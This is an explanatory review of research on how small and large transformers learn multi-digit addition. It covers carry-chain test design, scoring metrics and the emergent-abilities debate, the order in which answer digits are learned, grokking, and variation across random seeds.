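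| Error that the added examples addressed | Network | Matched control | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hundreds digit acts as a carry | 1 layer, 5 seeds | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Right upper digits, wrong lower digits | 1 layer, 5 seeds | 39.0% | 58.5% |
| Right upper digits, wrong lower digits | 2 layers, 5 seeds | 45.8% | 71.6% |
| Wrong tens digit | 2 layers, 10 seeds | 66.4% | 82.2% |

The middle comparisons also show which examples helped. In the one-layer network, extra practice on the upper digits alone gave 37.9%, slightly below the control, and practice on the lower digits alone gave 46.8%. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones worked best. Among the two-layer network's remaining errors with correct upper digits, 95% to 97% were in the tens digit alone. This digit tended to be too low when no carry left the tens column and too high when one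 did. Examples aimed at this pattern beat the matched control on the hardest sums for nine of ten seeds.

Shintani interprets these results as a failure in stages, from layout to carries to joining the digits. The controls are strong evidence that these are different weaknesses, but the evidence for a fixed sequence is weaker because the experiment applied the repairs in only one order. Because each repair added examples chosen to fix the remaining errors, the final 82% does not mean that learning all two-digit sums prepares a network for three-digit ones.

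### Sorting the test sums for larger models

Researchers usually cannot retrain a large language model on a different set of sums, but they can choose which sums to test it on. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested two open models that write one digit at a time. On random three-digit sums, Mistral-7B scored 93.4% and Gemma-7B scored 96.5%. The researchers then made five groups of 100 sums, sorted by what happens in the tens and units columns. Both models scored at least 98% on the groups where the tens digits did not add up to 9, and between 71% and 86% on the groups where they did, whether or not there was a carry from the units.

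Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which the model looks only one column ahead and guesses if the digits there add up to 9. Guessing would give about 50% on those sums, so the models must have used some information from the units column. They also calculated that the shortcut should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the models' actual scores. That figure treats all 19 digit sums as equally likely, but random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to about 95%. The gap between the groups is better evidence for the shortcut than the match between the predicted and actual overall scores.

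Tokenization also affects which sums are hard. Llama-3, which uses up to three digits per token, scored at least 99% on all five groups. On six-digit sums, its accuracy dropped sharply when a carry chain crossed from one three-digit token into the next.

The length of a carry chain alone does not always predict how hard a sum is. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B on sums of two, four and six digits. The versions scored 96.8% to 100% on the easiest group, in which a carry runs through every column. They scored 65.6% to 73.8% on the hardest group, which contained digit patterns that suggest a carry without forming a long chain.

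How the groups were built may explain part of this. The 128 sums at each length included only 98 different ones. Random six-digit sums almost never coincide, so the repeats probably came from the specially constructed groups. One test sum was 9999 + 1, and a model could easily know that answer from its training text without being able to carry in general. The sum 4738 + 5262 also equals 10,000 and has an equally long carry chain, but its digits don't form a familiar pattern. A group of long chains needs varied digits, or it may test whether the model recognises such a pattern instead of whether it can carry.

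The label on a test group can also mislead. *Shattered Compositionality* trained small transformers on random three-digit sums with reversed output and reports 99.99% accuracy for sums of two numbers on a "hard carry" test, in which every column produces a carry. But only about three in ten sums that meet this condition contain a chain. In 555 + 666, for example, each column produces a carry without needing one from the column before. A better test in the same work used totals within two of a multiple of 1,000. To reach 1,000, a carry from the units has to pass through both other columns, while for 999 all three columns add up to 9 and no carry arises. The network scored 98.0% on these sums, so training on random sums does not always produce a shortcut that fails on chains.

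Such near misses should form a separate group. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that language models' errors rise steeply when the lower columns are close to producing one more carry. A test could therefore pair each carry chain with a sum that differs by one unit and has no carries.

### How many sums and how many seeds

An informative test reports a separate score for each length of carry chain, with near misses and varied digits at every length. Each group also needs enough sums to rule out a small error rate. A model that gets all 100 sums in a group right could still have a true error rate as high as 3% on that group, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 sums without an error, and a program can generate that many in seconds. Edge cases such as zeros, rows of nines and padded numbers belong in their own group, so that a few failures aren't hidden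 in a larger average.

Researchers who train their own networks can also use structured splits and balance the training sums by carries. If they add data to fix a weakness, they need a control network that receives the same amount of other data. The number of seeds they need depends on how rare the outcome they are looking for is. If 5.5% of runs produce a network that handles long carries, as with the Neural GPU, an experiment with five seeds would miss that kind of network three times in four. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 53 seeds.

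## Scoring digits or whole answers, and where smooth curves come from

The same set of answers can produce a gradual curve or an abrupt one, depending on whether we score each digit or the whole answer. Suppose a network adds 478 and 326 but misses the carry from the tens column, writing 704 instead of 804. It gets two of the three digits right, but scores zero if we mark the whole answer.

If the correct answer is 804 and a model outputs 704, it scores 0 on exact match, which requires every digit to be correct. Digit accuracy is the share of answer digits that are correct, here two out of three. Token edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the model's answer into the correct one. With one token per digit, the distance here is 1, because replacing the 7 with an 8 is enough.

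| Answer given instead of 804 | Exact match | Digit accuracy | Edit distance | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 704 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 100 |
| 84 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 720 |
| 799 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 5 |

Leaving out one digit shifts the later digits, so 84 does badly on digit accuracy even though inserting one digit would correct it. Of the answers, 799 is the closest to 804 in value, but it does worst on both scores.

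Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, whatever it wrote. Suppose the network gives the 8 a probability of 0.3 and the 7 a probability of 0.6. With the 8 in place it gives the 0 a probability of 0.9, and with 80 in place it gives the 4 a probability of 0.95. The whole right answer, 804, then has probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.26, and the natural logarithm of that is −1.36. If more training raises the 8 to 0.4 and lowers the 7 to 0.5, the network still writes 704 and the other three scores do not change, but the log-probability rises to −1.07.

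### Correcting early digits or letting errors run on

Digit accuracy also depends on whether the researcher uses teacher forcing. Without it, the network has to continue from the 7 it has written. Since 4 + 3 = 7, that digit implies that the tens column produced no carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce no carry only if the answer's tens digit is 9. A consistent continuation is therefore 794, which has one of three digits right. With teacher forcing, the network is given the correct 8, which implies that the tens column did carry and that its digit must be 0. The network can then get both remaining digits right and score two out of three, despite making the same first mistake.

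Exact match gives the same score whether the model is fed the correct earlier digits or its own, provided it always writes its most probable digit. Until the first mistake, the model's own digits are the correct ones, so its input is the same under both procedures. After the first mistake, the answer is wrong either way. A paper that reports digit accuracy needs to state which procedure it used.

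### From one digit to a whole answer

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used the difference between these scores to challenge the belief that large language models have emergent abilities. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

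Their argument starts from an answer with L digits and a model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the first two digits right is p × p, and the chance of getting all L right is p^L, which is the expected exact match. Each digit is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the model makes L(1 − p) mistakes per answer on average. If it writes the right number of digits, correcting them takes about that many substitutions, so L(1 − p) is roughly the expected edit distance. (The paper's appendix writes this as L(1 − ε) with ε as the error rate, a slip for Lε.)

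| p | Exact match, L = 5 | Edit distance, L = 5 | Exact match, L = 10 | Edit distance, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 32.8% | 1 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 0.05 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Each added point of digit accuracy lowers edit distance by the same amount, but raises exact match more when digit accuracy is already high. For ten-digit answers, going from 50% to 51% of digits correct raises exact match by 0.02 percentage points, while going from 90% to 91% raises it by about four.

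To connect p with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls as a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right token, so p = e^(−loss) and exact match = e^(−L × loss). The next table applies these formulas to an invented family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

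| Parameters | Loss per digit | p | Edit distance, L = 5 | Exact match, L = 5 | Exact match, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 0.45 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 36.8% |

These models don't change abruptly at any size, but a researcher who tested them on ten-digit answers would see almost no correct answers from the first three and then a steep rise in accuracy.

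A small test makes the flat part of the curve look flatter. A model that gets half its digits right has a true exact-match rate of about 0.1% on ten-digit answers. It would score zero nine times in ten on a test of 100 sums, and more than a third of the time on a test of 1,000. On 10,000 sums, it would get about ten right on average. Schaeffer and colleagues name small test sets as a second source of apparent jumps, and a shortage of large models to test as a third.

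### The GPT-3 experiment

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 family models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two solved examples and then a problem to solve, which was either the sum of two four-digit numbers or the product of two two-digit numbers.

They first scored the same outputs in two ways. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then jumped, while token edit distance improved gradually. The difference between the curves therefore came entirely from the scoring.

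They then generated more test questions and found that all four models beat chance by exact match on both tasks. Chance is a low bar here, because a random guess at four digits is right about once in 10,000 tries. But the result shows that the smaller models had some ability that a test with few questions could miss. As answers got longer, exact match fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

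The researchers also tested whether the pattern went beyond arithmetic, using BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under one of two metrics, either exact match or a multiple-choice metric that gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and no credit otherwise. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-3 experiment, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

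Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct check on LaMDA, a family of Google models. They took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right answer. The jumps disappeared. The p^L formula cannot explain the original jumps, since the model makes only one choice per question. They arise because a small shift in probability can move the right option from second place to first.

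The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images. Small networks that compress and rebuild pictures improved smoothly when measured by average error, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when only pictures with an error below a cutoff counted. Transformers gradually improved at classifying handwritten characters, but they also seemed to jump when a sequence of characters counted only if every one was right. These experiments show that a harsh score is enough to create an apparent jump, but they do not establish what caused any particular jump in a language model.

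### When errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but defend it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The assumption clearly fails for addition, because one wrong carry can make several digits wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* reports that a formula of this kind fits the errors of recent large models poorly.

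The expected number of wrong digits is L(1 − p) however the mistakes are distributed, because averages add up whether or not events are independent. Exact match, however, depends heavily on the distribution. Suppose a model gives 100 ten-digit answers and gets 90% of the 1,000 digits right. Exact match can be anywhere from zero, if every answer contains one wrong digit, to 90%, if all 100 wrong digits fall in the same ten answers. Independent errors would give about 35%.

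The same assumption appears in a popular argument that language models must fail at long outputs because, with a 1% chance of error per token, only 37% of 100-token outputs would be flawless. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that errors cluster and that tokens differ in difficulty. They propose one error rate, e_key, for a few key tokens and another, e_non, for the rest. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct output is then roughly (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k). They review other people's findings and do not fit this formula to any data, but the distinction suits addition, where some digits depend only on the two digits above them and others need a carry from far away.

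### Averages that hide a sudden change

Averaging over digits can hide a jump in accuracy on one of them. Suppose a model always gets four of the five digits of an answer right and picks the fifth at random. Its digit accuracy is 82% and its exact match is 10%. If a slightly larger model always gets the fifth digit right too, digit accuracy rises to 100%, while exact match goes from 10% to 100%. Edit distance falls from 0.9 to 0, a small change on a scale that runs up to 5. The jump in exact match reflects a sudden change in the model, which looks smaller in the partial scores because they also cover the four digits the smaller model already got right.

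A network that adds correctly except that it fails on every carry chain would still get 65% of random ten-digit sums right, and about 96% of the digits. The formula p^L gives almost the same exact-match score, since 0.96^11 is 64% for an 11-digit answer. Good agreement with p^L is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to carry.

Scoring each digit and each kind of carry separately, at many model sizes, would reveal a sudden change. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes, and the largest model was 26 times as big as the second largest. A smooth curve can pass through any four rising points, so a sudden change between the two largest sizes would look the same as a gradual one.

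Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, argue that the GPT-3 scores on larger tests look smooth partly because the vertical axis is logarithmic, which gives a rise from 1% to 10% as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% between the last two models. Berti and colleagues also see irregularities in the edit-distance curves, and point out that Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only a qualitative match with their formula, without error bounds or statistical tests.

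### Objections to edit distance

Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The right answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that writes 2724 is wrong by 7,000, yet its edit distance is only 1, the same as if only the units digit were wrong.

This objection is fair for someone who cares about the size of the error, such as an accountant. It matters less for someone studying how a network adds, because the column rule is the same in every place and a missed carry is one mistake wherever it happens. Numerical error also has oddities, since a network that writes 9999 for 10000 is off by only 1 but has an edit distance of 5. Neither score identifies which step went wrong.

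Edit distance measured in tokens does not count wrong digits if a token can hold several digits. According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), GPT-5's tokenizer splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, with any remaining digits in a last group, so 9724 becomes 972 and 4. Both 9714 and 2614 are then one token away from the right answer, although the first has one wrong digit and the second has three. Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers should therefore count digits, not tokens.

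In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei questions partial credit more generally. For many tasks, people want an exact match; someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei considers partial credit for it unhelpful and any rule for awarding it arbitrary.

### Whether the jump was predictable

The best reply to Wei is that Schaeffer and colleagues were arguing about prediction. A calculator that gets 90% of its digits right is useless, but if digit accuracy rises steadily, researchers may be able to use it to predict how large a model must be to get whole answers right. Koyejo makes this point in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, where he calls the transition "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Wei agrees that a smooth substitute score would be very significant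 if it let researchers predict exact match, but says he has not seen substantial evidence that it does.

GPT-3's published scores allow a rough check of Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, in which minus the natural logarithm of exact match falls as a power law in model size. Berti and colleagues cite exact match on three-digit addition of 1% for the model with about 6.7 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The first two scores give logarithm values of 4.6 and 2.5. Extending the power law through those two points to 175 billion parameters gives 0.24, or an exact match of 79%, very close to the actual score. The close match is partly luck, because the forecast would have been 87% if the first model had scored 0.5%, and 71% if it had scored 1.5%. The calculation is also made in hindsight, with two points to fix the curve and only one to check it. Even so, the rise from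 8% to 80% does not require a sudden change in the model.

Nobody could have made this forecast from models that all scored zero. Edit distance and log-probability might help there, because they can still separate a bad model from a slightly better one, but it is hard to know in advance which score to extrapolate. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, one critic argued that researchers had chosen exact match before anyone knew how it would scale, and edit distance only afterwards, to remove jumps that were already known. A defender answered that partial credit is an obvious idea and predicted that the same scores would keep showing gradual progress on most benchmarks. That prediction is the right kind of test because it fixes the score before the results come in.

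Addition is unusually well suited to per-digit scoring because everyone knows that a right answer consists of right digits. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares exact match to clearing a one-metre hurdle. As an athlete's jumps get steadily higher, the chance of clearing it rises sharply. Many real tasks also require every step in a series to go right, but the post argues that researchers may not know the steps until a model has solved the task, and so have nothing to measure before then.

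Some jumps also remain when the score is continuous. Wei shows a sharp bend in the loss on a task of converting text into phonetic symbols, and Berti and colleagues describe training runs that still fall into two separate clusters under such scores. In another toy task, described in the Windows on Theory post, a network learns to tell whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Both the error rate and the loss drop abruptly, although the weights on the relevant bits grow more gradually.

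Schaeffer made a stronger claim in interviews than the paper does. He told Stanford HAI, in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper says that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have emergent ones. Its algebra supports this narrower claim. Gradual improvement on single digits can produce a jump in exact match, but we can't infer gradual improvement from the jump alone.

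## The order in which digits are learned

Small networks that learn to add improve suddenly on individual answer digits, which an average over digits can hide. Researchers therefore record the training loss separately for each digit. This loss falls even when the network makes only partial progress, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain a sudden drop.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add random five-digit numbers and output six answer digits, the first of which was 0 or 1. They used new pairs at every step, out of about ten billion possible ones, so the same pair almost never appeared twice. The average loss fell with a few small bumps, but the loss for each digit stayed high for a while and then dropped quickly. The leading digit's loss began to drop at about step 150, and the next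 digit's at about step 270. The second drop doesn't show in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of the first.

The order of the drops varied between runs, though the two highest digits tended to come first. This is odd, because the units column should be the easiest. No carry enters it, so the network only has to learn 100 pairs of digits.

### How sudden steps add up to a gradual curve

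Suppose a network learns five answer digits one after another. Each digit's loss starts at chance level, 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), and stays there until the previous digit's loss reaches zero. It then falls steadily to zero over 1,000 steps.

| Training steps | Digits learned | Average loss | Digit accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.84 | 28% | 0.01% |
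| 2,000 | 2 | 1.38 | 46% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.92 | 64% | 1% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.46 | 82% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The average loss falls in a straight line, although the model goes from guessing each digit to predicting it reliably in a fifth of the training time. In real training, the drops in each digit's loss are less evenly spaced, which leaves bumps in the average like those in the five-digit experiment. With more digits, each bump gets smaller.

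Exact match rises from 10% to 100% in the last 1,000 steps. The formula p^L, which treats all digits as equally reliable, would give 37% before that rise. If errors are independent, exact match is always lower when some digits are more reliable than others, for the same average accuracy.

### Grokking

A network sometimes memorises its training examples long before it can solve new ones. Researchers call this grokking, and the standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37. Each number is a single token, so there are no columns or carries. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

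The change inside the network began much earlier. Nanda and colleagues identified the part of the finished network's output that came from its general method, then removed that part at earlier stages of training. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing it increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs, while the loss on new pairs hardly changed. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with a general method, but the loss on new pairs fell suddenly only when the network lost its remaining memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, because the general method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never generalised.

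Grokking also needs a limited supply of examples. When Nanda and colleagues gave the five-digit network only 700 sums to train on, it memorised them first and generalised later. With new sums at every step, it still learned digits suddenly, but it improved on training sums and unseen sums at the same time, so a sudden drop in loss is not always grokking.

Measures like this one are hard to use for forecasting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

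### Adding four numbers

*Shattered Compositionality* trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 999, such as 349+102+382+907=1740. It tracked the error rate for each digit of the answer. The network learned the digits from the thousands down to the units, the reverse of the order used in the school method. In the plain format, it took about 25,000 steps to learn the tens and 40,000 to learn the units.

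The network learned the digits in the same order when it wrote its answers in reverse, which is stronger evidence than the result in the plain format. The tests did not use teacher forcing, so in the plain format a wrong thousands digit can make the lower digits look harder than they are. With reversed output, early mistakes should make the thousands digit look harder instead. Yet for part of its training, the network often wrote wrong lower digits followed by the right thousands digit, so it could not have been relying on the lower digits it had written. It had probably estimated the thousands digit from the leading digits of the question.

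The model's answers were close to the right value long before they were exactly right. To plot the errors, the researchers needed a scale of ±800 for the first 2,000 steps, ±100 around step 10,000 and ±20 after step 60,000.

The order of learning stayed the same with two other random seeds, with the answer digits scrambled in two ways, with the question's digits reversed, and when the network always chose its most probable digit. With two other ways of encoding position, the network learned the upper three digits in the same order but had not learned the units after more than two million steps. The clearest exception was a design in which attention runs in both directions over the text written so far. It also started with the higher digits, but later did better on the units than on the tens.

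### Why the highest digit comes first

The researchers propose that the network first learns whatever is easiest to learn from the examples. They measure ease of learning with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent.

The thousands digit of the answer correlates directly with the hundreds digit of each number in the question. The total reaches 2,000 in about 19% of sums when one number's hundreds digit is 0, and in about 81% when it is 9. A network can therefore use this one digit to predict the thousands digit better than by guessing.

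The network has no such start on the units digit. If one number ends in 7 and the other three are random, the answer is equally likely to end in any digit. Using two or three of the four units digits does not help either, because those left out are still random. The network has to combine all four to do better than chance.

Once the carry is known, a single digit does give information about the answer. If the units column carries nothing, its four digits add up to 9 or less, so a 7 among them means that the answer ends in 7, 8 or 9. The same holds in the other columns. The thousands digit is the carry out of the hundreds column, so learning it makes the hundreds digit easier to learn. The researchers suggest that this repeats across the columns, with each digit helping the network learn the one to its right.

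As evidence, they measured the mutual information between the question digits and the network's predictions. For each predicted digit, it rose to the level in the training data just as that digit's loss dropped. This match only weakly supports the explanation, because a network that predicts a digit correctly will reproduce that digit's statistical links to the question, however it learned to predict it.

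### Disrupting one digit at a time

The researchers tested the explanation more directly by replacing one digit of every training answer with a random digit. If the network needs the higher digits to learn the lower ones, it should fail to learn any digit below the random one.

| Digit made random | Result with reversed output | Result with plain output |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | no lower digit learned | no lower digit learned |
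| Hundreds | tens learned poorly, units not at all | tens and units learned, about five times more slowly |
| Tens | all other digits learned | not tested |
| Units | all other digits learned | not tested |

Random answers also add noise to training, which could prevent learning. A second experiment with reversed output therefore kept the correct answers but gave the network no training signal for the thousands digit. Errors on the other three digits stayed near 90%, the rate for guessing, for 800,000 steps. Reversed output puts the thousands digit last, so the network never reads it before writing the others. Practice on the thousands digit must help by changing weights that the network also uses for the lower digits.

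The results for the tens fit less well. If learning each digit depended on learning the one above it, random tens digits should have stopped the network from learning the units, but it learned them anyway. The experiments support a strong dependence on the top two digits, but not a dependence of every digit on the one above it.

When the network multiplied numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, it learned the digits of the answer in a different order, from both ends at once. This is consistent with the explanation, because the units digit of a product depends on only two digits, and either one is informative by itself. For example, an even multiplier always gives an even units digit.

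### When one skill interferes with another

The researchers also trained networks to compare and sort numbers. These tasks have a natural order: compare the first digits, then the next ones only if the first are equal. The networks learned several of these steps at the same time, and the steps sometimes interfered with each other.

The comparison task was to determine which of two four-digit numbers was larger, or whether they were equal. The network soon learned to compare thousands digits. Then, at around step 200, it got worse at pairs such as 9157 and 1157, which differ only in that digit. It had begun to learn that matching digits suggest equal numbers, and these pairs have three matching digits. With more training, it got them right again. The dip also appeared with other random seeds, but not on ordinary test pairs, where accuracy improved steadily at all levels of difficulty.

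In the sorting task, the network sorted four numbers, each three or four digits long, from smallest to largest. Early in training, it often ignored the numbers' length. On inputs such as 2774, 524, 996 and 875, up to 78% of its answers began with the 2 of 2774, even though 2774 is the largest of the four.

Even after training, the network sometimes combined parts of two numbers, for example turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. The researchers attribute these errors to competing skills, because comparing the hundreds digits makes 6589 look smaller, while comparing the units digits makes it look larger. The network made these errors on 6.6% of lists where the two digits conflicted in this way and on 3.6% of lists where they agreed. These rates are averages over the last ten checkpoints, so they do not show how much the gap would vary between training runs.

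Trouble with copying may also contribute to mixing errors, which disappeared when the two numbers had different tens digits. If both tens digits are 8, the network may lose track of which number it is copying after it writes the 8. Conflicting digits could then make it more likely to continue with the wrong number, so the two explanations are compatible.

### Larger and pretrained models

Networks with about 20 million and 100 million parameters also learned the digits of four-number sums from the most significant to the least, but needed more steps than the smaller network. Pythia-1B, a pretrained model with a billion parameters, got none of these sums right before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning it learned the digits in the same order, but it had not reached full accuracy after 200,000 steps. With a scratchpad that listed the total for each column, the network still learned the thousands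 digit first, but then learned the other three almost together.

The researchers also tested ten open language models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on school word problems with one to six extra items to add. All ten did worse as the problems got longer. They sometimes left out an item or counted one twice, which the researchers compare to the mixing errors in sorting. This is weak evidence for a common cause, because a longer problem gives any model more chances to make a mistake. The researchers also tested only finished models, so the results could not show the order in which the models learned anything.

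### The disagreement over reversed output

Lee and colleagues expected reversed output to help because each output digit then depends on only two input digits and a carry, and their networks did need fewer training sums in that format. In *Shattered Compositionality*, networks learned faster with the plain format. Part of this conflict disappears if we separate the order of learning from its speed, since a network could learn the thousands digit first and still master whole sums sooner with reversed output. Networks also learned from the highest digit down when adding two numbers, in both formats, so this order does not depend on adding four numbers.

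The number of operands could still explain the difference in speed. With two numbers, a column has 200 possible cases. With four, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and there are 40,000 cases. In the reversed format, the network starts with the units digit, where it must combine all four input digits before its predictions improve at all. In the plain format, it starts with the digit that is easiest to estimate. It can then compare each digit it has written with the input digits in the same column to find the carry from the column to the right.

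The amount of data also differed. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, reversing the output helped most clearly when there was little training data, while the four-number network had a million sums. They also put dollar signs around only the reversed sums, which made reversal look more helpful than it was.

The length of the numbers is a less likely cause here, since both experiments used numbers of up to three digits, but the mix of lengths can affect training. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained networks with reversed output on 100,000 sums of two numbers. Training was much harder on five-digit sums than on four-digit sums, and it was easiest and smoothest on an equal mix of the two. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the direct practice that the shorter sums gave at the lower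 digits.

Sampling might also matter. If the training numbers are uniformly random, a single units digit doesn't help predict the answer's units digit, but with other sampling it can. In a training set without carries, for example, a 7 in the units would always mean an answer ending in 7, 8 or 9, so the network could start learning the units at once. Lee and colleagues balanced their sums by number of carries, which changes the proportions only slightly and probably gives little direct help in learning the units. To settle the matter, researchers would need to vary the number of operands while keeping the sampling, the amount of data and the dollar signs the same in both formats.

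### Smoothness and the size of the groups

The dispute over emergent abilities is mostly about the choice of metric, but the shape of a curve also depends on what researchers average over. In the five-digit experiment, the loss on individual digits dropped suddenly, while the same loss averaged over all six digits fell much more gradually. A gradual drop in the average therefore does not show that the network's separate skills improved gradually.

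Even accuracy on a single digit can average over cases that a network learns at different times. Suppose a network adding two numbers has learned to add the tens digits but ignores carries from the units. It gets the tens digit right whenever the units don't carry and wrong whenever they do. Over random sums, its accuracy on that digit is 55%, which looks like partial mastery. When the network later learns to use the carry, this accuracy rises by 45 points, while accuracy on the sums with a carry rises by 100.

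The loss on ordinary text averages over far more skills than the loss on sums does. But the digit curves show how one network changes during training, while the dispute over emergent abilities is about how models of different sizes differ. A skill that appears suddenly during training could still appear at a steadily earlier step as model size increases.

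## Model size and random seed

To find out whether addition improves gradually or suddenly as networks get larger, researchers usually train one network at each size and plot the scores. This only works if networks of the same size score about the same, which they often don't on addition tasks. Price and colleagues' decimal networks, for example, varied widely in how far they could carry, although only their seeds differed.

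In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of networks at each size. They argue that chance plays a large part in sudden jumps in capability. Each network either finds a general solution or fails to, and larger networks find one more often.

### Two clusters of runs

Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on numbers of 1 to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote the digits of their answers in reverse order. Marker tokens, one of several methods for handling longer numbers, helped them match up the columns. Each network's score was the share of 64,000 sums it got exactly right.

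A transformer usually runs several copies of its attention step, called heads, side by side, and each head can gather information from different positions. In one series, Zhao and colleagues trained networks with six layers and between 1 and 12 heads per layer. In another, the networks had eight heads per layer and between 1 and 12 layers. At each size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in random seed.

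At the smallest size in each series, no network could add 40-digit numbers. At many larger sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one low and one high. More runs landed in the high cluster as the networks grew, but some still failed at the largest sizes.

This test is harder than adding numbers of a familiar length, and a network can fail it even after learning its training task well. Zhao and colleagues saw this in a simpler task, counting upwards from one number to another. Single-layer networks counted almost perfectly at the training length, but all failed at twice that length.

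### Why single-run curves jump

Suppose a failed run scores 5% and a successful run scores 95%, and the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 50% to 90% as the network grows.

| Network | Successful runs | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 5% and 95%, equally often |
| Large | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The mean score rises by 36 points at each step, from 14% to 50% to 86%, but no single network scores any of these values. A researcher who trains one network per size has an 81% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 95%. That jump is equally likely to come between the small and medium networks or between the medium and large ones. In the remaining cases, the score either falls at some point (10%) or stays flat (9%). Two researchers who each see a single jump will disagree about where it occurs half the time.

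Using the same seed at every size doesn't help because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the starting weights it produces for a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces for a large one.

The mean would be the same if every small network scored 14%, every medium one 50% and every large one 86%, so researchers need to publish the individual scores as well. They also need many runs, because anywhere from two to eight out of ten medium networks could easily succeed.

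The real results resemble the example. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the mean rose more gradually. The share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs also rose more gradually, except for a sharp change between two and three layers. In the same experiment, Zhao and colleagues found some seeds whose scores jumped and others whose scores rose almost in a straight line. They chose the most extreme examples from many seeds, so these curves show the range of possible results but not how common each shape is.

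The mean can also mislead. In the counting task, it fell and then rose again as the networks got wider, because fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but from the mean alone, a reader could have concluded that extra width had damaged the networks' ability to count.

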